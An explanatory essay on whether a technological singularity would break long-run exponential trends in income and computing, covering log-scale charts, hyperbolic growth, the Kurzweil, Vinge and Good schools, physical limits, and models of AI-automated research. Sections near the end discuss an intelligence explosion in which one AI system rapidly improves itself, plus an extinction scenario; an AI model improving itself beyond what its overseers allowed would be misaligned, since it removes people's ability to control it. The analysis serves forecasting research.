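# Would a technological singularity break the long-run exponential trend of progress?

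## What does a straight line on a logarithmic chart say, and how can it break?

A technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes extremely fast, unpredictable or both. By contrast, income per person in the United States and the capacity of computers have each grown for decades at a roughly constant percentage rate. Such growth forms a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, and forecasters often just extend the line. Whether a singularity would break such lines depends partly on evidence and partly on what counts as a break.

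*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Wynne and Derr, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, June 2025) charts US gross domestic product (GDP) per person from 1870 to 2024, with four projections to 2050. The orange line continues the historical trend of about 1.9% growth a year. The green line adds a modest boost from AI of 0.3 percentage points of productivity growth a year for a decade. The red line shows a benign singularity, in which machines come to produce everything and scarcity ends, and it rises steeply. The purple line shows a singularity that ends in human extinction, and it drops to zero.

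Wynne and Derr labeled the red and purple lines hypothetical and saw "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either. The political scientist Sean Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, objected that the lines were not based on any model, regression or spreadsheet. That seems fair as a description, since they illustrate scenarios and are not estimates. The chart spread widely anyway, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank was still pointing clients to its scenarios. The economic evidence had not changed much by then. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper whose analysis mostly dates from June 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth still appeared small.

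### Reading the axis

On an ordinary axis, equal distances represent equal amounts, so the step from $10,000 to $20,000 is as tall as the step from $20,000 to $30,000. On a logarithmic axis, it is as tall as the step from $20,000 to $40,000, because equal distances represent equal multiples. A quantity with a fixed doubling time therefore rises by the same height in each doubling period and follows a straight line, as *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) explains.

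The algebra is short. If income starts at y₀ and grows by a fraction g each year, then after t years it is

y(t) = y₀(1 + g)ᵗ

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y(t) = log y₀ + t · log(1 + g).

This is the equation of a straight line that starts at height log y₀ and has slope log(1 + g). Growth of this form is exponential, and a series that follows it has a log-linear trend. At 1.9% a year, the doubling time is log 2 ÷ log 1.019, or about 37 years. At that rate, income doubles a little over four times in the 154 years from 1870 to 2024, reaching about 18 times its starting level.

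*Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2023) plots US income per person on both an ordinary and a logarithmic axis. The series curves upward on the ordinary axis and stays close to a straight line, with some wobbles, on the logarithmic one. The line has a slope of 0.0158, or about 1.6% growth a year. That gives a doubling time of about 44 years rather than 37, but Horii fitted the line to a different dataset, running from 1830 to 2018. A trend always describes one series between two dates, so readers need to know the series and the dates to judge whether growth has departed from it.

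A straight line can also represent either fast or slow growth. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten cites the Moore's law rule of thumb that the speed and capacity of computers double every 18 months. Over fifty years that makes 33 doublings, a roughly ten-billion-fold increase. Computing and income both follow straight lines on a logarithmic chart, but the line for computing is about twenty-five times as steep.

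Using "exponential" for any curve that suddenly shoots up causes confusion. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*, for example, describes the benign-singularity line as an exponential curve, but the orange trend line is exponential too. On an ordinary axis, an exponential looks as if it takes off near the right-hand edge, because a constant percentage of a larger number is a larger amount. No year is a turning point, and the apparent take-off moves whenever someone redraws the chart with a later end date.

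People also use "logarithmic progress" to mean two nearly opposite things. Some mean exponential growth drawn on a logarithmic axis, and others mean growth that follows the logarithm function, which is very slow. In base 10, log t reaches 1 in year 10, 2 in year 100 and 3 in year 1,000, so each further unit takes ten times as long as the last. On a logarithmic axis, such a series flattens. One technology can show both patterns. Suppose a test score rises by five points whenever developers multiply computing power by ten. The score is then logarithmic in computing power. If computing power grows exponentially, by a factor of ten every two years, the score rises by five points every two years.

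### Ways for the line to break

The invented series below all double every ten years until year 20, then follow different paths. The last column lists the growth factor for each of the three remaining decades.

| Path after year 20 | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 | Year 50 | Multiple per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 2, 2, 2 |
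| Level shift | 100 | 200 | 400 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 4,800 | 3, 2, 2 |
| Slope change | 100 | 200 | 400 | 1,200 | 3,600 | 10,800 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Continuing upward curvature | 100 | 200 | 400 | 1,200 | 4,800 | 24,000 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Levelling off | 100 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 720 | 756 | 1.5, 1.2, 1.05 |
| Collapse | 100 | 200 | 400 | 100 | 5 | 0 | 0.25, 0.05, 0 |

A level shift is a one-off jump after which the old growth rate resumes. On a logarithmic chart, the new line runs parallel to the old one. At 1.9% a year, a one-off gain of 10% is worth about five years of ordinary growth, so people reach every later income level about five years early.

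The green line on the Dallas chart comes close to this case, even though Wynne and Derr describe it as faster growth. An extra 0.3 points a year for ten years leaves income about 3% above trend. If growth then returns to 1.9%, the line runs parallel to the old one for ever after, roughly a year and a half ahead of it. Wynne and Derr put the difference in 2050 at a few thousand dollars per person, and Moneywise's figure is about $2,900. (The Financial Times columnist John Thornhill, in *Who’s right about AI*, gives the boosted growth rate as 2.1%, although 1.9 plus 0.3 makes 2.2. Rounding may account for it, and the shape is the same either way.)

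A slope change is a lasting move from one constant growth rate to another. The line bends once and is then straight again, and its gap from the old trend widens without limit. In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), published on Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak uses post-war Japan as a comparison. Its economy doubled at least every decade, which takes growth of about 7% a year. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) modelled three scenarios for the US economy in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. In the most extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP growth reaches 15% a year, enough to double GDP in about five years. Unlike the red line in Dallas, this path follows from stated assumptions, but it covers only the years to 2030, so it does not show whether growth would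 settle at 15%, fall back or keep rising.

If the percentage growth rate kept rising, the line on a logarithmic chart would keep curving upward. This is called superexponential growth, and its doubling times shrink. The line could instead level off, as in an S-curve, where growth starts out close to exponential, then slows and flattens at a ceiling. In a collapse, the line would turn downward. Each halving takes up the same height as a doubling, so a logarithmic axis never reaches zero, and a fall to zero, as in extinction, would run off the bottom of the chart.

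All three upward rows show 1,200 in year 30, so an observer then could tell that something had happened but not which of the three it was.

Barak makes a similar distinction for a chart by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The chart shows each AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. Barak separates the line's intercept (how high it sits), slope (how quickly horizons double) and shape (whether it is a line at all). Requiring 80% success instead of 50% cuts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 2 hours 17 minutes to 26 minutes but hardly changes the doubling time. A critic who shows that the measured horizons are too long has therefore lowered the intercept but may not have changed the forecast growth rate.

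Barak does not know whether AI systems that do the work of AI researchers will bring a singularity, a steeper slope, a one-time boost, or just enough help to keep the existing exponential going. The last possibility is easy to overlook because a straight line can hide major upheaval. The US income line ran through electrification, the internal combustion engine and computers with little lasting change in slope. It may even take a new technology every few decades to keep such a line from flattening.

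### Smooth curves that leave the trend

The best-known form of superexponential growth is hyperbolic growth. In its simplest version,

y = c/(T − t)

where t is the date, c is a constant and T is a fixed future date. As t approaches T the denominator shrinks towards zero and y heads for infinity. Calculus gives the speed: y increases by c/(T − t)² per year, and dividing this by y gives a percentage growth rate of 1/(T − t). A century before T the quantity is growing at 1% a year. With fifty years left the rate is 2%, with ten years left it is 10%, and with one year left 100%.

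Since y equals c/(T − t), the growth rate is also y/c, so it rises in proportion to y, whereas an exponential has the same growth rate at every size. A hyperbola doubles each time the remaining time until T halves. Starting 100 years before T, the first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12½, and infinitely many doublings fit within the 100 years.

Upward curvature alone does not produce this result. If the multiples in the table's curved row continued as 6, 7, 8 and so on, the line would bend upward forever, but the quantity would still be finite on every date. Felten drew the same distinction, writing that a literal singularity requires doubling times that shrink to zero, and knew of no theoretical reason to expect that of machine intelligence. Felten also wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows superexponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano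 replied in the comments that almost every measure of human output has done so over the long run.

A general growth law helps to show where the dividing line falls. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses the equation

dX/dt = gXᵠ

in which X is the stock of knowledge, g is a constant and φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. At φ = 1 growth is exponential. At any value above 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date, and φ = 2 gives the simple hyperbola. How far off that date lies depends heavily on φ: the time remaining is 1 divided by (φ − 1) times the current growth rate. For a quantity now growing at 1.9% a year, it is about 53 years if φ is 2 and about 526 years if φ is 1.1. In the slower case the line would look straight for generations. Sandberg also cautions against reading the infinity literally. A model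 of this sort can fit current growth well and then cease to apply before the fatal date, because something it omits takes over.

*Application of Differential Equations in Projecting Growth Trajectories* (2017) covers exponential growth, faster-than-exponential growth and the S-curve with one rule. The percentage growth rate equals a + bS, where S is the size of the growing quantity and a and b are constants. When a is positive and b is zero, growth is exponential. If b is also positive, the rate rises with size, and the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. If b is negative, the rate falls as the quantity grows and reaches zero at a ceiling of −a/b, which gives the S-curve. While S is small, bS is small compared with a, so all three curves can start out looking like the same straight line on a logarithmic chart.

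None of these curves contains a jump. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) plots the growth rate of a hyperbola beside that of an exponential and notes that the hyperbola's rate rises throughout, with no unusual acceleration at any time. The hyperbola ends up far above the exponential trend, but no single year marks the break. For example, a hyperbola and an exponential might both start at 100 and initially grow at 1% a year. The exponential keeps that rate, while the hyperbola's rate rises so that it reaches infinity in year 100. After ten years the hyperbola is at 111.1 and the exponential at 110.5, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. The values are 200 and 165 after fifty years, 1,000 and 246 after 90, and 10,000 and 269 after 99.

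So "there will be a discontinuity" and "growth will depart from its log-linear trend" are separate claims, and either can be true without the other being true in any important sense. A sudden level shift is a discontinuity, but a forecast that extended the old line would be off only by a fixed percentage. A slope change is a jump in the growth rate but not in the level. Hyperbolic growth has neither jump, yet over a long enough period it makes the extended line useless as a forecast.

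## Is a singularity a break in the curve or a point on it?

Fortune (2026) reported in July that comments by Sam Altman of OpenAI and by Elon Musk had brought renewed attention to the word "singularity". The article repeated two forecasts from a 2005 book by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, that AI would reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045. Kurzweil forecasts by extending curves, so his singularity is a point on the trend, but other people use the word for the moment when the trend no longer helps predict what comes next.

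The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these uses into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Each school has a modest core claim and a strong claim. The core claims are that technology helps create more technology and so accelerates, that smarter-than-human minds would make the future far stranger than new gadgets would, and that minds that can improve minds create a feedback loop. These claims support each other, but the strong claims, which are the ones that matter for a chart of progress, tend to contradict each other.

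### Kurzweil: the curve carries on

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) described the singularity as change so fast and deep that it ruptures human history. Mathematically, though, he saw "no discontinuity, no rupture". Growth rates would become enormous but stay finite, and the break would come when unaided human minds could no longer follow events. He expected people to regain that ability by merging with machines.

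Kurzweil's curve is not a log-linear trend, however. On a logarithmic axis, the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers formed a line that bent upward. Speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Kurzweil called this double exponential growth and fitted it with the formula

log₁₀ C = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

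where C is calculations per second per $1,000. The formula puts C at about 10⁻⁵ in 1900, 2.5 billion in 2000 and 10⁵⁸ in 2100. The doubling time shrinks from about four years to 14 months and then to about four months, but it never reaches zero. The curve is therefore superexponential and still finite on every date. In Kurzweil's forecast, $1,000 buys the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023 and of the whole human race around 2049. The line has no kink at either point.

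Kurzweil expected progress in each individual technology to level off. He described Moore's law as an S-curve that would end by 2019, and integrated circuits as the fifth technology in a series that began with electromechanical calculators. In his account, each time one technology approached its limit, another took over and the overall curve continued. His forecast therefore depends on a new technology always being ready to replace the one reaching its limit.

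### Vinge: the forecasts fail

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected technology to create superhuman intelligence and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that progress would become much faster once superhuman minds drove it, and that they would probably create still more intelligent minds even faster. At that point "our models must be discarded". Science-fiction writers had met this problem early, because their most careful extrapolations now led to the unknowable within decades.

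Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the term "singularity", but Vinge quoted an earlier use. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in the 1950s in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge saw superhuman minds as the essence of the singularity.

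The strong claim of this school, that a future shaped by smarter minds is absolutely unpredictable, goes too far. Yudkowsky illustrates the claim with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. But a weak player who cannot guess the computer's next move can still predict who will win, and someone who cannot foresee a single invention might still forecast the speed of computers. Vinge predicted that progress would speed up, so he did not hold the absolute version of the claim.

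### Good and Yudkowsky: a new cause enters

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, defined an ultraintelligent machine, in a passage that Vinge quotes, as one that far surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and so on. Good shared some of Vinge's modesty about what would follow, writing of the later machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

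In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recounts asking Kurzweil why a chart of Moore's law put computers a billion times as powerful as a human brain on the same historical trend as all earlier computers. Kurzweil answered that machine superintelligence was what would keep Moore's law going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect. He argued that chips improve because engineers work on them, so faster engineers should produce a faster Moore's law.

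Yudkowsky's extreme case is a mind that thinks a million times as fast as a human. It would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and cover the time from Socrates' birth to Turing's death in about 21 hours. Experiments and factories would still slow it down, but it seems odd to expect its next generation of chips to take the usual 18 months.

This argument is an instance of the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Fed accepted more inflation to push unemployment lower, employers and workers changed their expectations and the trade-off shifted. The original trade-off had been real, but it depended on the policy of the time. Moore's law may similarly depend on the engineers being human.

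The economist Robin Hanson distrusts this kind of reasoning and prefers the outside view, which bases predictions on how similar cases turned out. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping better by recalling when they finished last year than by planning the trip in detail. Hanson's forecast of much faster growth rests on earlier jumps in the economy's growth rate rather than on a theory of intelligence. Such a theory is harder to check against data because nobody can directly measure how difficult the next chip is to design, while the transistors on a chip are easy to count.

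The first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, shows both the strength and the weakness of Yudkowsky's argument. Each time the operators pulled a control rod out a little further, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Anyone with only that record would have expected the same from the next pull. Enrico Fermi, who understood the physics, announced that this time the count would keep climbing, and it doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down. But Fermi had a well-tested theory, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody has a comparable one for intelligence. His argument is a good reason to distrust the extrapolated trend, but it doesn't provide an alternative figure.

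### Why the strong claims conflict

Yudkowsky points out that extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict computer speeds in 2099 contradicts the other two schools. The event-horizon school holds that nobody can predict what smarter minds will do, and the intelligence-explosion school implies that the forecast is much too low. Those two schools also conflict with each other, because predicting a rapid surge means predicting what smarter minds will do.

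Kurzweil defended the extrapolated trend by suggesting to Yudkowsky, on the spot, that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as their designers became smarter. Yudkowsky thought that would be a suspicious coincidence. It would be less suspicious if computing has always needed increasing research effort to stay on trend, in which case AIs doing research might be the latest addition to that effort. Boaz Barak left the same possibility open for AI progress. The dispute then depends on how quickly the work gets harder, which we can't determine from the shape of the past curve alone.

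Kurzweil seems to have moved towards Good's view since then. In a passage from his later book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, quoted in The New Republic's *The Prophet*, he expects "stunning rates of progress" once humans are no longer involved in AI development.

### Kelly's objection and Kurzweil's reply

In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that the singularity is an illusion of perspective, because an exponential curve always appears to take off near the end of the chart. Benjamin Franklin, had he plotted progress in 1800, would have concluded that the singularity was happening then. Kelly reproduced a demonstration by Philip Winston in which a curve looks vertical thirty years from now. Extending the chart by another ten years makes that section look flat, and a new vertical section appears.

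Kelly added that people inside such a transition would not notice it. Language and writing transformed human life, but the people who acquired them experienced a series of small steps. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) describes exponential progress similarly: "it always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Altman still calls this a singularity, but one that happens bit by bit.

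Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, conceded the geometry. Exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere, and the singularity is not a discrete event. Kurzweil explained that the metaphor referred to the event horizon around a black hole, which is hard to see past, and not to a point of infinity. (Kurzweil also rejected Kelly's use of a chart of evolutionary milestones, because both of its axes are logarithmic and its line cannot validly be extended.)

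Kurzweil's main point was that equal steps on a logarithmic chart can have very unequal effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled three times from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million and transformed the world.

Kelly's objection does defeat one of Kurzweil's images, because an exponential curve has no "knee" where it turns from mostly horizontal to mostly vertical. Kurzweil places the present near such a knee in a chapter defending the singularity.

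The objection is much weaker against a threshold defined independently of the curve. Kurzweil put the thinking of all biological humans at 10²⁶ calculations per second, treated that figure as practically fixed, and expected machines to pass it before 2030. Redrawing the chart does not change that date. An error in the estimate for the brain also has little effect, since if computing power doubles every year, a hundredfold error shifts the date by less than seven years. But Kurzweil accepted that hardware alone would not produce human-level intelligence, so even an accurate date for the hardware would not establish when the singularity would occur.

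Kelly's objection also fails for hyperbolic growth, which, unlike exponential growth, has a specific end date. Observers at different points on the same hyperbola measure different growth rates but calculate the same end date from them.

### Not a mathematical singularity

Ed Felten's case against a literal singularity rests on this difference. He argues in a post for Princeton CITP that the theory is basically a claim about the future growth rate of machine intelligence. Exponential growth is common in nature and society, so computing's growth is remarkable only for its rate, not for being exponential. Soft Machines' *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical* likewise calls the singularity a metaphor and notes that Kurzweil's thinking centers on exponential growth.

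Felten is right about the mathematics, but few of the arguments in this debate depend on infinite growth. Kurzweil expected finite growth rates. Vinge's singularity is the point where models fail, and Good's explosion requires only that machines can design better machines. One reader replied to Felten that the singularity is the point when machine intelligence surpasses ours and can build its own successors, however fast it then improves.

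Paul Christiano, who disputed Felten's history of growth in the same comments, agreed that growth rates cannot rise indefinitely. Christiano thought it more useful to ask whether growth could reach 10% or even 100% a year before hitting limits, and thought most people would count a very large increase as a singularity. Such an increase could appear on a chart as an ordinary change in slope.

### What the chart would show afterwards

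Kurzweil's account implies that progress follows the same double-exponential curve before and after the singularity. A forecaster who had extended a straight line would have predicted too little progress, but one who had fitted the double exponential would see nothing unusual. Kurzweil did not expect growth to come near physical limits this century, but thought they would become an issue within a couple of centuries.

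Good's argument on its own does not fix the shape, because the result depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Yudkowsky sketched three cases:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", each improvement contributes too little to the next. Faster chips accomplish hardly more than older ones, so chipmakers stop building new factories and the line for computing flattens.
- In an "intelligence combustion", AI takes over a growing share of the economy's mental work, and economic growth rises gradually to a higher rate. The line becomes steeper.
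- In an "intelligence explosion", one system improves itself very quickly, first with better software and more hardware and then with new technology of its own. Capability surges until it meets physical limits, and a chart with one point per year might show little more than a jump followed by a plateau.

Progress could also level off because no singularity occurs. Vinge thought that if machines never became intelligent, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The result would look like a golden age but also be the end of progress. On this account, the exponential trend continues only if there is a singularity, so predicting no singularity is different from predicting that the trend will continue.

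An old FAQ by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it slows. Yudkowsky objected that the FAQ gave no argument for this definition. The definition also fits badly with a logarithmic chart, where the line would start bending down some time before the singularity. A standard S-curve gains the most per year halfway to its ceiling, and its percentage growth rate has already halved by then.

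Human extinction, which Vinge listed among the possible outcomes, would reduce total human income to zero and leave income per person undefined, because there would be no people to divide by. Computing power might still grow if the machines survived and kept building. The same event could therefore end the trend in income without ending the trend in computing power.

The last possibility is that income per person and GDP stop being meaningful measures. Income per person requires a count of persons, who would be hard to count if minds could copy and merge parts of themselves, as Vinge imagined, or if there were no clear distinction between human and machine intelligence, as Kurzweil expected by the second half of this century. GDP also relies on market prices, and there would be few prices left to add up if machines made nearly everything free. Statisticians could still publish a figure, but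 it would no longer measure what it did in 1870.

### Why no exponential lasts forever

The straight line cannot continue indefinitely even if none of this happens. Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, works through the case of a world economy that grows by 2% a year. Karnofsky co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. At 2%, the economy doubles about every 35 years, which makes roughly 234 doublings in 8,200 years. The total increase is

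1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

For comparison, Karnofsky divides a high estimate of the Milky Way's mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind, to get about 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms, which is probably an overestimate. People could not leave the galaxy within 8,200 years without travelling much faster than light, so each atom would have to support five or six economies the size of today's world economy.

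Some readers objected that economic value can grow without using more material, since people can keep finding better uses for the same atoms. Karnofsky replied in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* that a single experience with a market value of 10⁸⁵ dollars would be enough for the economy to reach that size. But he argued that someone who valued it that highly, and judged gambles by their average payoff, would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of having it.

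Karnofsky then made more generous assumptions: that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as the world now produces in a year, that every second of a year is that good, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person having such a year. An economy growing at 2% a year would still reach that total in 9,150 years. (Karnofsky counted 300 million seconds in a year, but there are about 30 million, so the correct figure is about 9,000.) Another 1,200 years of growth would require each of those lives to become 20 billion times better.

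Karnofsky does not present this as proof that such growth is impossible. The case against indefinite growth is stronger for physical quantities, which better experiences cannot increase. He cites an estimate that energy use growing at 2.3% a year would equal the Sun's total output within 1,400 years, and the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy within about 2,500.

Expanding into space would not keep growth exponential either. Kurzweil imagined a civilisation spreading outward at the speed of light. The volume it could reach would grow with the cube of time, so its growth rate after t years would be 3/t, or 3% a year after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years. If matter is spread roughly evenly, the resources within reach would keep increasing, but their line on a logarithmic chart would keep getting flatter.

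A singularity that made growth much faster would also bring the trend to its limit much sooner. At 2% a year, output would grow by a factor equal to the number of atoms in the galaxy in about 8,100 years. At 15%, the rate in the most extreme scenario from Jones and colleagues, this would take about 1,150 years. If output doubled every year, it would take about 230 years, and if it doubled every month, less than 20.

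Karnofsky expects growth to end in stagnation, explosion or collapse, but the atom calculation does not favour any of the three and only sets a very late deadline. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky reports that a common reaction was "Call me in a few thousand years". He answered by imagining an observer billions of years old, to whom the present growth rate would seem to have only just begun. That is a good reason to regard today's growth as unusual, but not to expect the trend to end in this century rather than in the fiftieth.

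## Why might machine researchers bend a trend made by human ones?

Physical limits rule out exponential growth only in the distant future, but machines could change the trend much sooner if they took over the research behind it. The argument has three premises: people did the research that produced the past trends in computing and income, AI could replace those people, and an AI workforce's capacity for research would grow with the technology it improves. If all three hold, the past growth rate reflects how fast human research effort grew and is no guide to how fast machines would make progress.

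Hardly anyone disputes the premise about the past. Yudkowsky points out that agriculture, science and computers all helped people make further discoveries, but nobody could use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. The premise about replacement is mostly a matter of timing, and AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research. Replacement doesn't require AI to be cleverer than the people it replaces. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that soon after AI can do all of AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

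The premise about growing capacity is the most contested. Feedback is not new. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that better chips power better chip-design tools. But people still did most of the thinking, so the feedback was weak. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky guessed that giving Intel's engineers much faster computers would cut the doubling time of Moore's law from eighteen months to perhaps seventeen.

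Past growth rates can be a bad guide to growth once machines do research, but this doesn't tell us whether growth will be faster, slower or much the same, since there are different reasons to expect each. To choose between them, we need to know how strongly the machines' progress speeds up further progress.

### Two years, one year, six months

Yudkowsky gave a simple example in a 1996 essay. The 2001 version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, opens by supposing that computing speeds double every two years and asking what happens when "computer-based AIs are doing the research".

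Suppose that each doubling takes two years of work. The AIs complete the first doubling in two calendar years. They then run on computers that are twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one year, the next in six months and so on. The total time is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so this is a hyperbola like the ones described earlier. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a Forethought paper, credits the same toy model to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985.

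The example drew objections from the start. Leitl (1996) replied to Yudkowsky on an internet mailing list that computing power was not doubling every two years and that "We're in the saturation zone already". His claim of saturation was premature, but the example does treat every doubling as equally difficult, even though Moore's law has needed more and more researchers and money. It also leaves out experiments and factories, which don't speed up just because the researchers think faster.

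### How strong the feedback must be

Economists usually add the missing difficulty with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In a simplified form, it is

g = E^λ · A^(−β)

where A is the level of a technology, g is its growth rate and E is the research effort that goes into it. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, doubling the effort raises growth by about 52%, and doubling the technology level cuts the growth from a given effort by about 43%.

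Suppose that human research effort grows at a steady rate n. The growth rate g then itself changes at a percentage rate of

λn − βg

This expression is negative when g is above λn/β, so growth slows, and positive when g is below λn/β, so growth speeds up. Growth therefore settles at λn/β, and the technology follows a straight line on a logarithmic chart. With n at 20% a year, the technology grows by 0.6 × 20% ÷ 0.8 = 15% a year. If research effort stopped growing, n would be zero and the line would gradually flatten.

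Now suppose that AI does the research and that effort is proportional to A, because a fixed stock of chips can do twice as much research once the software is twice as efficient. Effort then grows at the same rate as the technology, and the expression becomes

λg − βg = (λ − β)g

Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research. This is how many times the technology doubles when the cumulative research effort put into it doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of research improves the technology by more than enough to produce the next doubling, so growth keeps accelerating and A reaches infinity at a finite date. If r equals 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth slows.

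Yudkowsky's example is the extreme case with λ at 1 and β at 0, in which ideas never get harder to find and each doubling takes half as long as the last. If λ were 0.6 and β were 0.5, r would be 1.2 and each doubling would take about 7% less time than the last. If the first doubling took a year, the series would still reach infinity, but after about 15 years instead of two. If β were 0.8 instead, r would be 0.75 and each doubling would take 15% longer than the last.

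That last case looks like a fizzle, but only because the stock of chips is fixed. If hardware grows at a rate k, research effort grows at k + g, and the growth rate changes by

λ(k + g) − βg = λk − (β − λ)g

When r is below 1, growth now settles at λk/(β − λ). If k is 20%, the same as the earlier growth in human effort, the technology grows by 0.6 × 20% ÷ 0.2 = 60% a year. It used to grow by 15% a year, so its doubling time falls from 4.6 years to 1.2, and the trend becomes steeper without a singularity.

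The bend can take a long time. If AI began with the same research capacity as the people it replaced, growth would take about nine years to rise from 15% to 30% and about 27 years to reach 54%. A forecaster would see growth accelerating throughout that period and might extrapolate that growth to infinity. If AI instead multiplied research effort by ten on arrival, growth would rise to about 60% immediately.

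Without the feedback, the one-off increase in effort would cause a level shift, with no lasting change in the growth rate. If effort jumped tenfold and then went back to growing at 20% a year, the technology's growth would also jump to about 60%, but it would then sink back to 15%. The technology would end up at about 5.6 times its old trend level, or 11.5 years ahead of schedule.

If hardware grows as fast as human research effort used to, automation multiplies the long-run growth rate by 1/(1 − r). The rate doubles if r is 0.5, quadruples if r is 0.75 and increases tenfold if r is 0.9. So the old trend can fail as a forecast even if r is below 1.

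### Estimates for AI software

In most of this work, A stands for the efficiency of AI software, the amount of AI work that a given amount of computing power can do. This avoids the problem of measuring intelligence. The models describe what *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls a "labour explosion", in which AI workers become more numerous but not necessarily cleverer.

On a steady trend, r equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), written for the research organisation GovAI, estimates r for AI. AI efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. In logarithms, these growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 1.07. Doubling the cumulative research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient.

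The efficiency figure pools four different estimates. Tadepalli's main estimate uses the prices of models that anyone can download. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, and image recognition improved at a similar rate. But the fourth estimate counts only improvements that work equally well for small and large models, and these added up to a factor of just 2.6 over eleven years. Depending on which estimate is used alone, r ranges from about 0.1 for the slowest to about 1.4 for the fastest.

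Other researchers have used other fields and methods. Eth and Davidson judged that AI software's efficiency doubles roughly every six months, and they concluded that software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, uses data on computer vision. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made two estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by the research group Epoch AI, and Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho had earlier studied computer chess. Tadepalli collects the results:

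| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | AI software | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

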